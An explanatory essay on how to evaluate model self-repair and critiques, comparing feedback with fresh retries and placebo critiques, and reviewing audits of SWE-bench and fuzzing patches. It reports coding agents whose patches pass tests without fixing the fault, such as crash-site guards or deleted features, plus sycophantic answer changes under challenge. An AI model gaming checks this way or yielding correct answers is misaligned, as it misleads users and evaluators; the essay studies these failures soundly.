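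$$\text{chance that a failed problem passes on the next attempt} = m-\frac{v}{1-m}$$

At the extreme, the model always solves 700 problems and never solves the other 300. Its average is again 70%, but retrying fixes none of its errors.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a small code model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 56.6% of 378 short Python tasks on its first attempt. Up to eight fresh attempts at each failed task raised the total to 74.9%, whereas the formula with *p* = 0.566 and nine attempts predicts more than 99.9%. The first attempt used a more predictable setting than the rest, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

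A model's accuracy doesn't show how many of its failures a retry would have fixed. Measuring that requires retrying the same failed tasks.

### Repair against the same number of fresh attempts

Studies of self-repair, in which a model revises its own failed program, have often compared the final result with the first attempt. This credits the feedback with gains that extra attempts alone would have produced. Olausson and colleagues objected to this in 2023 and found that repair was often no better than drawing the same number of independent samples. Later experiments have compared the two more carefully.

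Verma gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code models, up to eight more attempts at each task they failed. In one condition, the model saw only the original task again. In the other three, it also saw its failed program, along with a bare notice that the program was wrong, the test output, or the test output plus an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting. The last condition is the closest to a critique. The table shows the share of all tasks that each model had solved by the end.

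| What the model saw after a failure | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program, notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program, test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output, written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test output seems to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 percentage points compared with no retry, but the score is 6.1 points lower than with eight fresh attempts. The written diagnosis did better only for the largest model, by 0.8 points, which is well within chance, and it took 2.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

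Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. A model that saw its failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of its retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. Across six model configurations from two families, the loss was smaller where the model's first attempts were better, and it had almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters. On this account, the larger model is better at repair because its failed drafts are a less harmful starting point, even if the feedback is no more useful.

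Results for stronger models are more favourable to repair. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models, including Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5, on short Python problems, with up to five attempts at each. For four of the models, Arimbur also compared repair with five independent samples on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems. Repair solved at least as many problems as independent sampling for the three stronger models, though not for the one with 8 billion parameters, and it used 11% to 54% fewer tokens.

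I expect some advantage of this kind is real for capable models, since a draft with only one mistake is often worth keeping.

But the comparison has some weaknesses. The models generated repairs at the most predictable setting and fresh samples at a more random one. The problems are also easy enough that most models finish above 89%, which leaves few failures to compare, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

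The comparison doesn't show that the content of the error messages caused the improvement either, because every repair prompt contained one. Some of the failures weren't programming mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from repair on HumanEval, 17.1 points, but it had started low partly because its long written reasoning sometimes prevented the testing software from extracting its code. A second attempt can fix that without any diagnosis. Arimbur found that models repaired about 77% of errors involving undefined names, but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong result. The messages for undefined names are more specific, which may have helped, but a fresh attempt would probably avoid most of these errors too.

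### Placebos and sham critiques

A fresh attempt without feedback corresponds to the patients in Malawi who got no antibiotic. Medicine also uses placebos as a control. Measuring a placebo's effect takes three groups, because patients on a placebo also recover on their own.

Krogsbøll and colleagues collected 37 trials, with 2,900 patients, that randomly assigned people to no treatment, a placebo or an active treatment. They measured improvement in standard deviations so that they could combine different scales. Patients improved by 0.24 with no treatment, 0.44 with a placebo and 1.01 with an active treatment. So 24% of the improvement in treated patients would have come anyway, 20% came from the placebo, and a little over half came from the treatment itself. The proportions varied a lot between conditions. For nausea, spontaneous improvement and placebo together made up 73% of the change,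 and for insomnia there was no spontaneous improvement.

The placebo effect is only the part of the change in a placebo group that exceeds the change with no treatment, here 0.20 of the 0.44. Many articles mistakenly use the term for the whole change. Krogsbøll and colleagues searched the website of the medical journal BMJ for the phrase "placebo effect" and found this mistake in 90% of the articles. Even 0.20 may be too high, because patients who receive nothing know it and may report worse symptoms as a result. Earlier reviews by Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche compared placebos with no treatment and found no large effects overall, but some effect on outcomes that patients report themselves, especially pain.

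The counterpart for a model is a sham critique, which looks like a critique but contains no information about the actual error. For the program that should return the largest number in a list, a sham might read, "Check the edge cases and make sure the function handles every valid input." This advice would fit almost any program. It could still affect the revision without making the model feel reassured, because any added text can change what a model writes next. If the reviser responds by rewriting the loop, the program will probably pass.

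Sham feedback varies in how much information it leaves out. The barest feedback in *Feedback Friction* (2025) is the sentence "The answer is wrong!" It doesn't locate the error, but it does tell the model that its answer is wrong, which someone with the answer key had to supply. On a question with four options, a model that then guesses at random among the remaining three will be right a third of the time instead of a quarter. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat an action they have just seen fail, uses someone else's failure as the sham. The best sham for testing a critique keeps the failed answer in view and matches the critique's length, layout and tone, so that only the information about the error differs.

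### Real test results against placebo bullets

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) came close to this design. The experiment used three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and only tasks that a model had already failed eight times. This gave 290 task-model pairs from 202 different tasks. Requiring eight failures instead of one removes most of the easy recoveries in advance. Some blood pressure trials do the same by observing patients for several weeks before treating anyone.

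Each model then made four new attempts at each task under each of five conditions. A task counted as solved if at least one of the four programs passed both the public tests and additional tests not shown in the prompts.

| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Its failed program and the facts of up to six failed tests | 26 |
| The test facts without the program | 15 |
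| Its failed program and placebo bullets | 11 |
| Its failed program alone | 8 |

Each test fact gave an input and the output the program should have produced. The placebo had the same number of bullets, but they were general statements about requirements, with no function names or other details of the task. Both conditions used the same failed program and the same instruction to correct it.

With real facts, the models solved 22 tasks that they had failed with the placebo bullets, but failed seven that they had solved with the bullets, a net gain of 15. If the content had made no difference, each of those 29 tasks would have been equally likely to favour the facts or the bullets, and the probability of a split at least this strongly in favour of the facts would have been about 0.4%. This is good evidence that the models used the information.

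Yet the same condition only tied with blind resampling. Each solved 26 tasks, but only six of those were the same. The failed program probably did harm, and the facts made up for it. When the models saw the failed program without the facts, they solved only eight tasks. In a follow-up, İşcan gave them the instruction to correct a failed solution but no program, and they solved 23, so the instruction was probably not the main problem. But the prompts with a program were also about three times as long, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the program from that of length.

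Blind resampling is the right control for deciding whether to use feedback, and here feedback gained nothing over it. To judge whether a success is evidence that the feedback was informative, the better comparison is the placebo, because a reviser normally sees the failed answer along with the critique. On that comparison, a success multiplies the odds that the feedback was informative by 26/11, or about 2.4. The rate for blind resampling would be a poor estimate of *b*, the chance that a fix works after a wrong diagnosis, because a misleading critique attached to a bad draft can lead to a worse result than no critique.

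Test facts also give the reviser a symptom rather than a diagnosis. In the running example, the fact would be that the list 3, 5, 9 should give 9, and the reviser would still have to find the faulty loop.

The facts' advantage over the placebo is not very secure. It reversed in a second sample of 60 failed tasks, where one task was solved only with the facts and three only with the placebo bullets, though that is too few to prove much. A follow-up used 69 cases that should have suited repair, because an earlier program had already passed at least a third of the public tests. The facts beat the placebo by one task and blind resampling by six, and the lead of six could easily be chance.

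The main run also reused the tasks on which İşcan had first noticed the pattern, although every attempt was new. The hypotheses were recorded in advance, but in the project's own files rather than an outside registry. Two automatic audits failed at first. İşcan changed their rules after the runs, but kept the original verdicts on record and did not alter the outputs.

Verma found a smaller benefit from the content of feedback than İşcan did. Test output improved on the bare notice by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points for the three model sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. İşcan's gain of 15 tasks equals 5.2 points. The two results are compatible, since İşcan used failures that were harder to fix and showed up to six failed tests. Together they suggest that informative feedback helps small models a little, and often less than starting over does.

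### Feedback with the details shuffled

Sham feedback can also keep the outline of real feedback but scramble its details. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) used this kind of sham in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, which studied models that write tests for programming problems. They discarded tests on which correct programs disagreed, then measured the share of unseen faulty programs that each model's remaining tests caught.

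The models worked in three rounds. Real feedback listed the faulty programs that each of their earlier tests had caught, and the programs those tests had missed. The placebo feedback used the same template, number of rounds and number of catches, but randomly reassigned which test had caught which program.

Compared with independent attempts, real feedback lowered a Qwen2.5 model's score by 6.11 percentage points on 114 tasks and raised a newer Qwen3.5 model's score by 2.73. The placebo had similar effects, lowering the first score by 6.24 points and raising the second by 3.23. The newer model's gain is therefore not good evidence that it had learned to use feedback. Almost all of the effect on both models came from something other than the details of the feedback, such as the longer prompt or the general sense of progress.

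On 138 further tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 1.99 points for Qwen2.5 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 3.88) and by 0.28 points for Qwen3.5 (−1.41 to 2.03). Liang and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 2 points would not matter, but both intervals include 2, so the true differences could be above or below that threshold. When they kept equal numbers of usable tests from the two conditions, the difference for Qwen2.5 fell to −0.30 points. Real feedback may have helped Qwen2.5 mainly by leading it to produce more usable tests.

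This placebo is a demanding control, because the models still learned how well they were doing overall. The experiment therefore shows only that a benefit from knowing which test caught what is hard to find, not that feedback is useless. It also wasn't a clean confirmation, because the team designed the placebo after seeing the first results with real feedback, and lowered the number of faulty programs required per task from 20 to 18 when too few of the further tasks qualified.

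### Answers that change when someone questions them

Some feedback expresses only an attitude towards the answer. In *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a science question and then receives a message that challenges the answer, asks the model to verify it, or expresses approval. The messages come from fixed templates and contain no information about the subject.

A critique that doesn't identify an error can still lead to a correction. One question asked for the order in which five compounds react in a type of polymerisation, and the model put two of them the wrong way round. The critique began "Can you verify your reasoning?" and added only that nothing should be overlooked. The model went through the chemistry again, swapped the two compounds, and explained which pair it had misranked.

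Xu and colleagues count changes in both directions. The table shows these changes as a share of all questions, averaged over three sets of questions in chemistry, biology and earth science, for a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.78% | 2.68% |
| Rewarded for a right final answer | 3.89% | 3.72% |
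| Rewarded according to how the answer changed | 8.11% | 1.68% |
| The same, with an extra model that settles the final answer | 13.54% | 4.58% |

Before training, the model changed about as many wrong answers to right as right answers to wrong. Regression to the mean would produce this result if the message merely made the model redraw some of its answers. Rewarding right final answers increased both kinds of change, with hardly any net gain. The balance shifted only when the reward distinguished correcting a wrong answer from spoiling a right one.

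A larger model, Qwen3-max, changed 4.65% of all answers on the biology questions from wrong to right and 6.98% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 51.16% to 48.84%. Giving up a right answer under pressure from a user is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with people at the expense of the truth. A developer who sends only wrong answers for revision will see the corrections but not the right answers that the model would have changed to wrong ones.

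The trained model also shows how much *b* depends on the reviser. Before training, the templates led the 9-billion-parameter model to correct about 5% of its wrong answers. After training, it corrected about 15%, or about 25% with the extra model, which in effect makes another attempt by reasoning about the question again. Xu and colleagues did not test a fresh attempt with no message, so a plain retry might have produced some of these corrections. Either way, a critic that sent only these templates would have earned credit three to five times as often after the reviser's training as before it.

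## Critiques that help without naming the error

Nitroglycerin relieves angina, the chest pain that comes from narrowed heart arteries, but it also relieves spasms of the gullet, which can cause chest pain too. Doctors have often taken relief as a sign that a patient's pain comes from the heart. But because the drug is a nonspecific remedy, one that helps with several different faults, its success doesn't show which fault the patient has, even when the drug caused the improvement.

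### Drugs that relieve more than one disease

Henrikson and colleagues tested the practice in a 2003 study of 459 patients with chest pain in an emergency department. They counted a patient as relieved if the pain fell by at least half after one dose. HCPLive's *Can chest pain relief by nitroglycerin predict active CAD* reports that nitroglycerin relieved 49 of the 141 patients with active coronary disease (35%) and 113 of the 275 without it (41%). In the other 43, the cause remained unclear. Relief therefore multiplies the odds of coronary disease by 0.35/0.41, or about 0.85. Taken literally, this means coronary disease is slightly less likely when the drug relieves the pain, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

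One dose may have been too little, since many patients need two or three. Steele, McNaughton and colleagues (2006), in *Chest pain in emergency department patients*, studied 270 patients who could receive up to three doses. Pain was relieved in 60 of the 83 patients with heart-related pain (72%) and in 117 of the 187 others (63%). The likelihood ratio was 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.34. The drug seemed to work twice as often as in the earlier study, but relief was still almost worthless as a test for heart-related pain. The true ratios may be somewhat further from 1, because the patients did not all have the same heart tests, and misclassifying patients tends to hide a difference between the groups.

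American guidelines from 2010, which EBM Consult quotes, advise against using relief as a diagnostic test in ambulances and emergency departments. The advice may not apply elsewhere. Sadovsky, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports an editorial in which Gibbons accepted the result for acute pain but argued that the drug works differently in patients with long-standing, stable chest pain. Gibbons thought there was strong evidence that relief is informative in those patients.

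Relief from a headache drug can be misleading in a similar way. Doctors distinguish primary headaches, such as migraine, from secondary headaches, which are caused by another disorder. *Secondary headaches* argues that some secondary headaches may arise through mechanisms like those of migraine. It suggests treating the ones that resemble migraine with triptans, a class of migraine drugs, as well as treating the underlying disease. A triptan might therefore stop the pain without treating its cause. This doesn't apply to every dangerous headache, since bleeding around the brain and meningitis usually look quite different from migraine. Calculating a likelihood ratio would require the rates of relief in patients with and without an underlying disease.

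Steroids are even less specific. They suppress inflammation from many causes, so they can improve asthma, rheumatoid arthritis and allergic rashes, and they temporarily shrink some lymphomas (cancers of immune cells). Improvement on steroids suggests that the patient has one of the many illnesses that respond to them, but doesn't show which one.

### Critiques that contain the answer

In the running example, the program misses the last number in a list because the range on line 3 stops early, but the critic blames the `>` on line 4. Suppose the critic also supplies a complete, correct version of the function. A reviser that copies this version will pass every test. Then *b*, the chance of success after a wrong diagnosis, is about as high as the chance that the critic's own code works. Researchers call it answer leakage when a critique gives away the solution like this.

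Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this in *DeepCritic* when they compared critics of mathematics solutions. They told each critic to stop at the first wrong step, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, often continued to the end and produced the correct answer. Two revisers then rewrote the solutions that each critic had judged wrong. The table shows how well the critics found the first wrong step, averaged over six sets of problems, and how many wrong answers the revisers corrected on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

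| Critic | Score for finding errors | Corrected by a reviser with 7 billion parameters, of 130 | Corrected by a reviser with 72 billion, of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.1 | 4 | 8 |
| DeepCritic | 67.1 | 23 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which leaked answers | 63.4 | 36 | 37 |

With the smaller reviser, the critic that leaked answers led to 13 more corrections than DeepCritic, although it was slightly worse at finding errors. Ranking the two critics by their fixes would therefore put them in the wrong order. With the larger reviser, the lead shrank to two, presumably because that model could solve more problems without being given the answer. Yang and colleagues recognised the bias and reported the leaking critic separately. They did not repeat the test with the answers removed, so some of the 13 extra corrections may have come from better explanations.

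Other researchers remove the answer before the reviser sees it. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes a step that scans each message and masks any passage that reveals the correct answer. *Feedback Friction* also masks final answers, including every form of the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. But its critic receives a full worked solution where one exists, and may pass on steps so detailed that the reviser can easily work out the masked answer.

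Messages that give the answer away can change the result of a comparison. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) compared kinds of AI-written feedback by how often learners then corrected their answers. With all the messages included, five kinds did significantly worse than the ordinary feedback. After the researchers excluded those that gave the answer away, only three did. The main conclusion still held, and part of the change may be due to the smaller number of messages.

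In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues varied what the critic knew. They told critics never to reveal the answer and gave revisers up to ten attempts at each problem. In one experiment with four Gemma 4 models, giving critics the correct answers to a set of language puzzles raised the share solved from 19.5% to 46.3%. On a set of grid puzzles, the same help raised it only from 36.2% to 40.8%.

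A judge model flagged at most 5% of the critics' messages as leaking the answer, which suggests that most critics used the answer to give better hints. But if each message has an independent 5% chance of a leak, there is a 37% chance that at least one of nine messages leaks the answer. The judge looked for leaks that made the problem trivial, so it may not have flagged hints that only ruled out most of the wrong answers.

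Masking is harder to apply to programs, because the corrected code is the answer. A critic that correctly tells the reviser to write `range(len(numbers))` has supplied the whole fix, and banning such remedies would exclude some of the best critiques. It is more useful to check whether the remedy follows from the stated fault. For example, changing the range follows from the complaint that the loop stops early, but not from a complaint about ties.

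### A correct solution with an invented fault

A critic can also use its own solution without showing it. Suppose the critic writes a version of the function that loops through the numbers directly and uses `>=`, then compares it with the faulty program. The two differ in how they loop and in the comparison operator. The critic wrongly blames the operator and advises the reviser to loop through the numbers directly and use `>=`. The advice works because it describes a correct program, even though the critic only guessed why the other program failed.

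A filter for leaked answers would miss this because the critique contains no finished code. Tang and colleagues' post-check looks for critics that solve the problem first, but it examines only the written critique. A model can solve the problem in hidden reasoning and still present its criticism and advice in the approved order.

Sometimes the fix doesn't address the error described in the explanation. Nguyen Tung and colleagues describe a Java function that looks for one piece of text inside another, ignoring case by converting both to capitals. The repair system ThinkRepair produced an explanation that this would cause a stack overflow, a crash that usually comes from functions calling one another without end. Its patch added a second comparison in lower case, which would not prevent such a crash. Even if the patch had passed every test, that would not have been evidence for the explanation.

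### Advice that fits many faults

Rewriting the loop from scratch would repair the program whether the loop stopped early, started late or compared the numbers the wrong way round. So when a critique tells the reviser to do this, a pass leaves each of these faults about as likely as it was before.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares broad advice with detailed critiques for training. When a small student model got a mathematics problem wrong, a larger teacher model listed the student's errors. The student kept its work up to the last listed error, rewrote the rest using feedback, and trained on the rewrite. The table shows the student's later accuracy on six sets of problems, solved without feedback.

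| Feedback during the rewrite | Later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.57% |
| Critique alone | 53.72% |
| A general instruction to check the reasoning and redo it | 53.11% |
| Correct answer alone | 48.67% |

The critique alone beat the general instruction by only 0.61 points, and a difference of about half a point could be chance. But this gap understates what the teacher's diagnosis contributed, because students that got the general instruction also restarted from the last error the teacher had found. They benefited from the error's location without seeing the teacher's explanation of it.

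Giving only the correct answer as feedback led to lower accuracy than the same kind of training without any feedback, which reached about 50%. The researchers think the student learned to state the answer it was given without learning how to derive it. A leaked answer can therefore produce a correct revision that is poor material for learning. These figures measure accuracy after training, though, and the four kinds of feedback may have ranked differently by how often the revisions themselves were correct.

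### Long lists of faults

A critic can also improve its chances by naming more faults. The example function has six lines, one of which is faulty. Suppose the reviser fixes the program exactly when the critique names that line. If two critics choose lines at random, one that blames a single line will succeed 17% of the time, and one that blames five will succeed 83% of the time.

If the revision passes, the long list of five complaints must include the fault. But each complaint has only a one in five chance of being the right one, up from one in six before the revision. If the critique had made only one complaint, the same pass would have proved it correct. Anyone who accepts all five complaints because the revision passed will be accepting mostly false claims.

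Such lists can still help produce correct work. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for writing olympiad proofs in which a model lists and explains the faults in each attempt. Its developers say, without giving figures, that this model seldom misses a critical error but sometimes calls an error critical when it isn't. A later step reviews the report and can remove false complaints, and the system accepts a proof only after it passes five checks. With these safeguards, the system can reach a correct proof even if a false complaint remains in an early report, so a correct proof doesn't show that everything in the reports was right.

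### What a correct answer shows about the critic

A defender of scoring by the fix can reply that a critic needs relevant knowledge to supply the right answer, and that this knowledge makes it more likely to be right about the error. Skill at solving problems does often help with finding errors, but it doesn't guarantee success. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning model that leaked answers scored 63.4 for finding errors, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 34.1. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model of that size made specifically for mathematics, scored only 20.0.

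A successful fix is also only weak evidence of a correct diagnosis, because the connection between them is indirect. Suppose half of all critics can solve a certain problem. These critics diagnose the error correctly 70% of the time, and the others do so 50% of the time. Every critic attaches its own answer and the reviser copies it, so the revision passes only if the critic can solve the problem. A pass then proves that the critic can solve it, but raises the probability of a correct diagnosis only from 60% to 70%. More passes on the same problem can't raise it further, because critics that can solve the problem still misdiagnose the error 30% of the time.

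The example program shows why a critique can lead to a working fix without naming the error. A model can write a correct function that finds the largest number without reading line 3 of someone else's attempt, but it has to read that line to explain why the attempt fails.

When critics don't give the answer away, a successful fix may not be good evidence of their skill at the task. Cupiał and colleagues had 13 models serve as both critics and revisers. When two critics were paired with the same reviser, the one that was worse at solving problems led to better results in roughly 30% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of problem. The choice of reviser explained about 80% or more of the variation in improvement across critic-reviser pairs, and the choice of critic no more than about 13%.

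A model can also identify errors that it fails to correct when it continues a solution. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher model continued 85 wrong student solutions to problems that it could usually solve by itself. Its success rate fell from 82% to 29% as it was given more of the flawed work to build on, and it often ended with the student's wrong answer. But when it was asked to list the errors without seeing the correct answer, a judge model rated 73% to 81% of those it listed as real. That share was about the same whether the teacher almost never or nearly always reached the right answer. The judge was fairly lenient, since it also accepted steps that only repeated or followed from an earlier mistake.

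## Checks that pass a bad fix

After a heart attack, some patients' hearts produce extra, early beats. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared such drugs with a placebo, and two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, did suppress the beats. But NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

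A doctor who judged the treatment by recording heartbeats would have thought it worked, even though the patients' risk of death had more than doubled. The number of early beats was a substitute outcome, a measurement that stands in for the result people care about. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, mention one possible mechanism, which is that the drugs slow the heart's electrical signals and this can make dangerous rhythms easier to start. They also note that fewer of the patients took beta-blockers than would today, so the effect might be a different size now.

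Checking a revised answer with a time-limited set of tests or a reference answer also measures a substitute outcome, not directly whether the fault is gone. A critique can therefore get credit for a fix that doesn't work.

### Plausible and correct patches

A patch is a change to a program. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, and correct if it removes the fault and leaves everything else working.

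Suppose the only test of the function that returns the largest number is the list 3, 5, 9. The reviser keeps the faulty loop, which skips the last number, and adds two lines after it:

```python
    if numbers[-1] > numbers[-2]:
        best = numbers[-1]
```

In Python, `numbers[-1]` is the last number and `numbers[-2]` is the one before it. The program now returns 9 and passes. But given 7, 2, 4, it returns 4, where the original returned 7. It also crashes on a list with only one number, which the original handled correctly. The patch is plausible but incorrect, and testing it on either of those lists would have revealed the error.

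An automated repair system that searches for any change that passes the tests can overfit, producing a patch that works for those tests and little else. This problem is older than language models. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two 2015 studies of automated program repair, one by Qi, Long and colleagues and the other, *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues.

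### Audits of patches accepted on SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and edits the code, and its patch passes if it satisfies hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. OpenAI hired developers to remove tasks with unfair tests, and the remaining 500 are known as SWE-bench Verified. Scoring a critique by its fix would depend on the same kind of tests, although the patches in the audits below did not come from critiques.

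Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three repair tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong.

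One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With a certain setting switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates when the setting was off. SymPy would then accept ordinary points, but also points that did have imaginary coordinates.

Yu and colleagues looked for code that each fix affected but no test ran, and had a model write tests for it. They also had the model write wrong versions of the developers' fix that still passed the original tests, and write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place. An earlier method of adding tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so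 an audit that finds few bad patches may just have weak tests.

In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. For example, one task required a program to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without making the conversion.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a similar collection that developers use for training. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two AI models called it incorrect and a script showed it changed something the developers' fix had left alone. By this rule, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches from a small model were wrong. Two people each rechecked 15 of these verdicts and confirmed 10 and 12 respectively, which suggests the true share could be nearer a fifth.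 However, the rule misses patches that only partly fix the problem.

Software maintainers apply a broader standard. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review patches for their own projects without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote them. They would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the SWE-bench tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had adopted. Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written, so the figure doesn't measure how many patches were broken.

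### Stopping a crash without removing its cause

Security researchers often find faults by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs until one makes it crash. The obvious way to check a repair is to run the crashing input again. Meta (2025) released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark that compares this check with stricter ones.

Meta tried several models on 113 of the simpler cases. Each model could retry until its patch stopped the crash, and about 60% of the cases got such a patch. Meta then fuzzed the patched programs for 10 minutes and compared their internal values with those of a version the developers had fixed. Only 5% to 11% of the cases had a patch that passed both checks. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 61.1% to 5.3%, so about nine in ten of the patches that stopped the crash failed at least one of the two checks.

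These models are old, and Meta's simple repair system could edit only a function named in the crash report. Current agents do much better, but many of their fixes still stop the crash and fail further checks. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 tasks. On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks, but only 45.3% of tasks passed when the checks also included related crashing inputs, comparisons of the program's output and the project's own tests. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97.2% and 59.2%. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose faults outside the functions in the crash report, so the gap between the two rates is probably wider here than for crashes in general.

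A bug in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, shows how this happens. When a Ruby program passes 15 or more arguments to a function, mruby's compiler has to pack them into a list. In one kind of assignment, a wrong number in the compiler kept it from packing them, so another part of mruby crashed when it tried to read the missing list.

The developers corrected the number in the compiler, while the AI agent added a check where mruby crashed. The agent's fix stopped the reported crash, but similar code elsewhere could still crash. And if the first argument was itself a list, mruby would silently treat it as the full set of arguments and give a wrong result. A critique that blamed the crash site would have been wrong about the location but still earned credit under the original check.

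Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the stricter checks, and 41 of them were local guards of this kind. Other agents' patches stopped the crash by removing the feature. One avoided an overflow in a network-analysis program by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

| Audit | Check that the fix had passed | Closer inspection | Passing fixes that failed it |
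|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench tests | All developer tests, comparison with the developers' fix, human judgement | 11% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench tests | Additional tests | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym tests | Two AI judges and a script that exposes the error | 26% |
| METR | SWE-bench tests | Review by maintainers, including code quality | About half |
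| Shen and colleagues | The original crash | More crashing inputs, output comparison, project tests | 45% |
| Meta, Gemini 1.5 Pro | The original crash | Fuzzing, comparison of internal values | 91% |

The rows differ in models, tasks and checks, so they don't give a single error rate for tests. But the two highest rates of outright failure come from the weakest check, which only requires that a single input no longer crash the program.

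### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In mathematics and science, the check usually compares the answer with a reference answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied how often a right answer comes with bad reasoning. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 very hard physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

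Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those contained an error. Most of the errors were harmless. Eight were in a side exploration or were later corrected by the model, seven were in claims the answer did not need, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not affect the answer. The other two solutions had a substantive failure in the argument.

One of the two was about a violin with a mute on its bridge. The model had to identify which property of a vibration changes and whether it goes up or down. It answered "down" because the vibration's amplitude falls. The question was about frequency, but the mute's added weight lowers that too, so the answer was still right. In the other, the model had to count how many values lie below 14. It wrongly treated two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, as equal, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

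So for these questions, a right answer was good evidence that the main argument was sound. It was much better evidence than a stopped crash was that a patch was correct, probably because a specific answer to a hard question is difficult to reach by accident. But two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the models weren't revising their work to satisfy a check.

A check on the answer also can't reward a critic for finding one of these errors. If a critic correctly objects that the violin argument confuses amplitude with frequency, the answer is "down" both before and after the revision. It would also stay "down" if the critic had objected to a valid step.

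Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight models to look for errors in the solutions, with and without the reference answer. When the final answer was wrong, the reference raised the share of faulty solutions the models flagged by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 solutions that had a correct final answer but contained an error, the share fell by 8.3 points (confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). There is no sign that the reference helped with these, which is unsurprising because a matching final answer doesn't show whether the steps leading to it are correct.

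False reference answers led models to approve solutions whose errors they had previously found. In another experiment with seven of the models, the researchers took solutions with wrong answers and presented each wrong answer as the known correct one. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact faulty step when it had no reference. With the false reference, it approved the solution in 98 of those cases (55%), compared with two when it saw the true answer. Similarly, a grader who knows that a revision passed may become too lenient about the critique's diagnosis. Reference answers are also sometimes wrong by accident. When the team closely reviewed 99 of the benchmark's physics questions, they judged 16 of the supplied answers incorrect or physically defective.

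### How check errors change the odds

The damage from a faulty check depends on how many of the fixes it checks are bad. The table shows what happens to 1,000 fixes if a check passes every good fix and 10% of bad ones.

| Truly good fixes | Good fixes that pass | Bad fixes that pass | Share of passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 900 | 10 | 1% |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 47% |
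| 20 | 20 | 98 | 83% |

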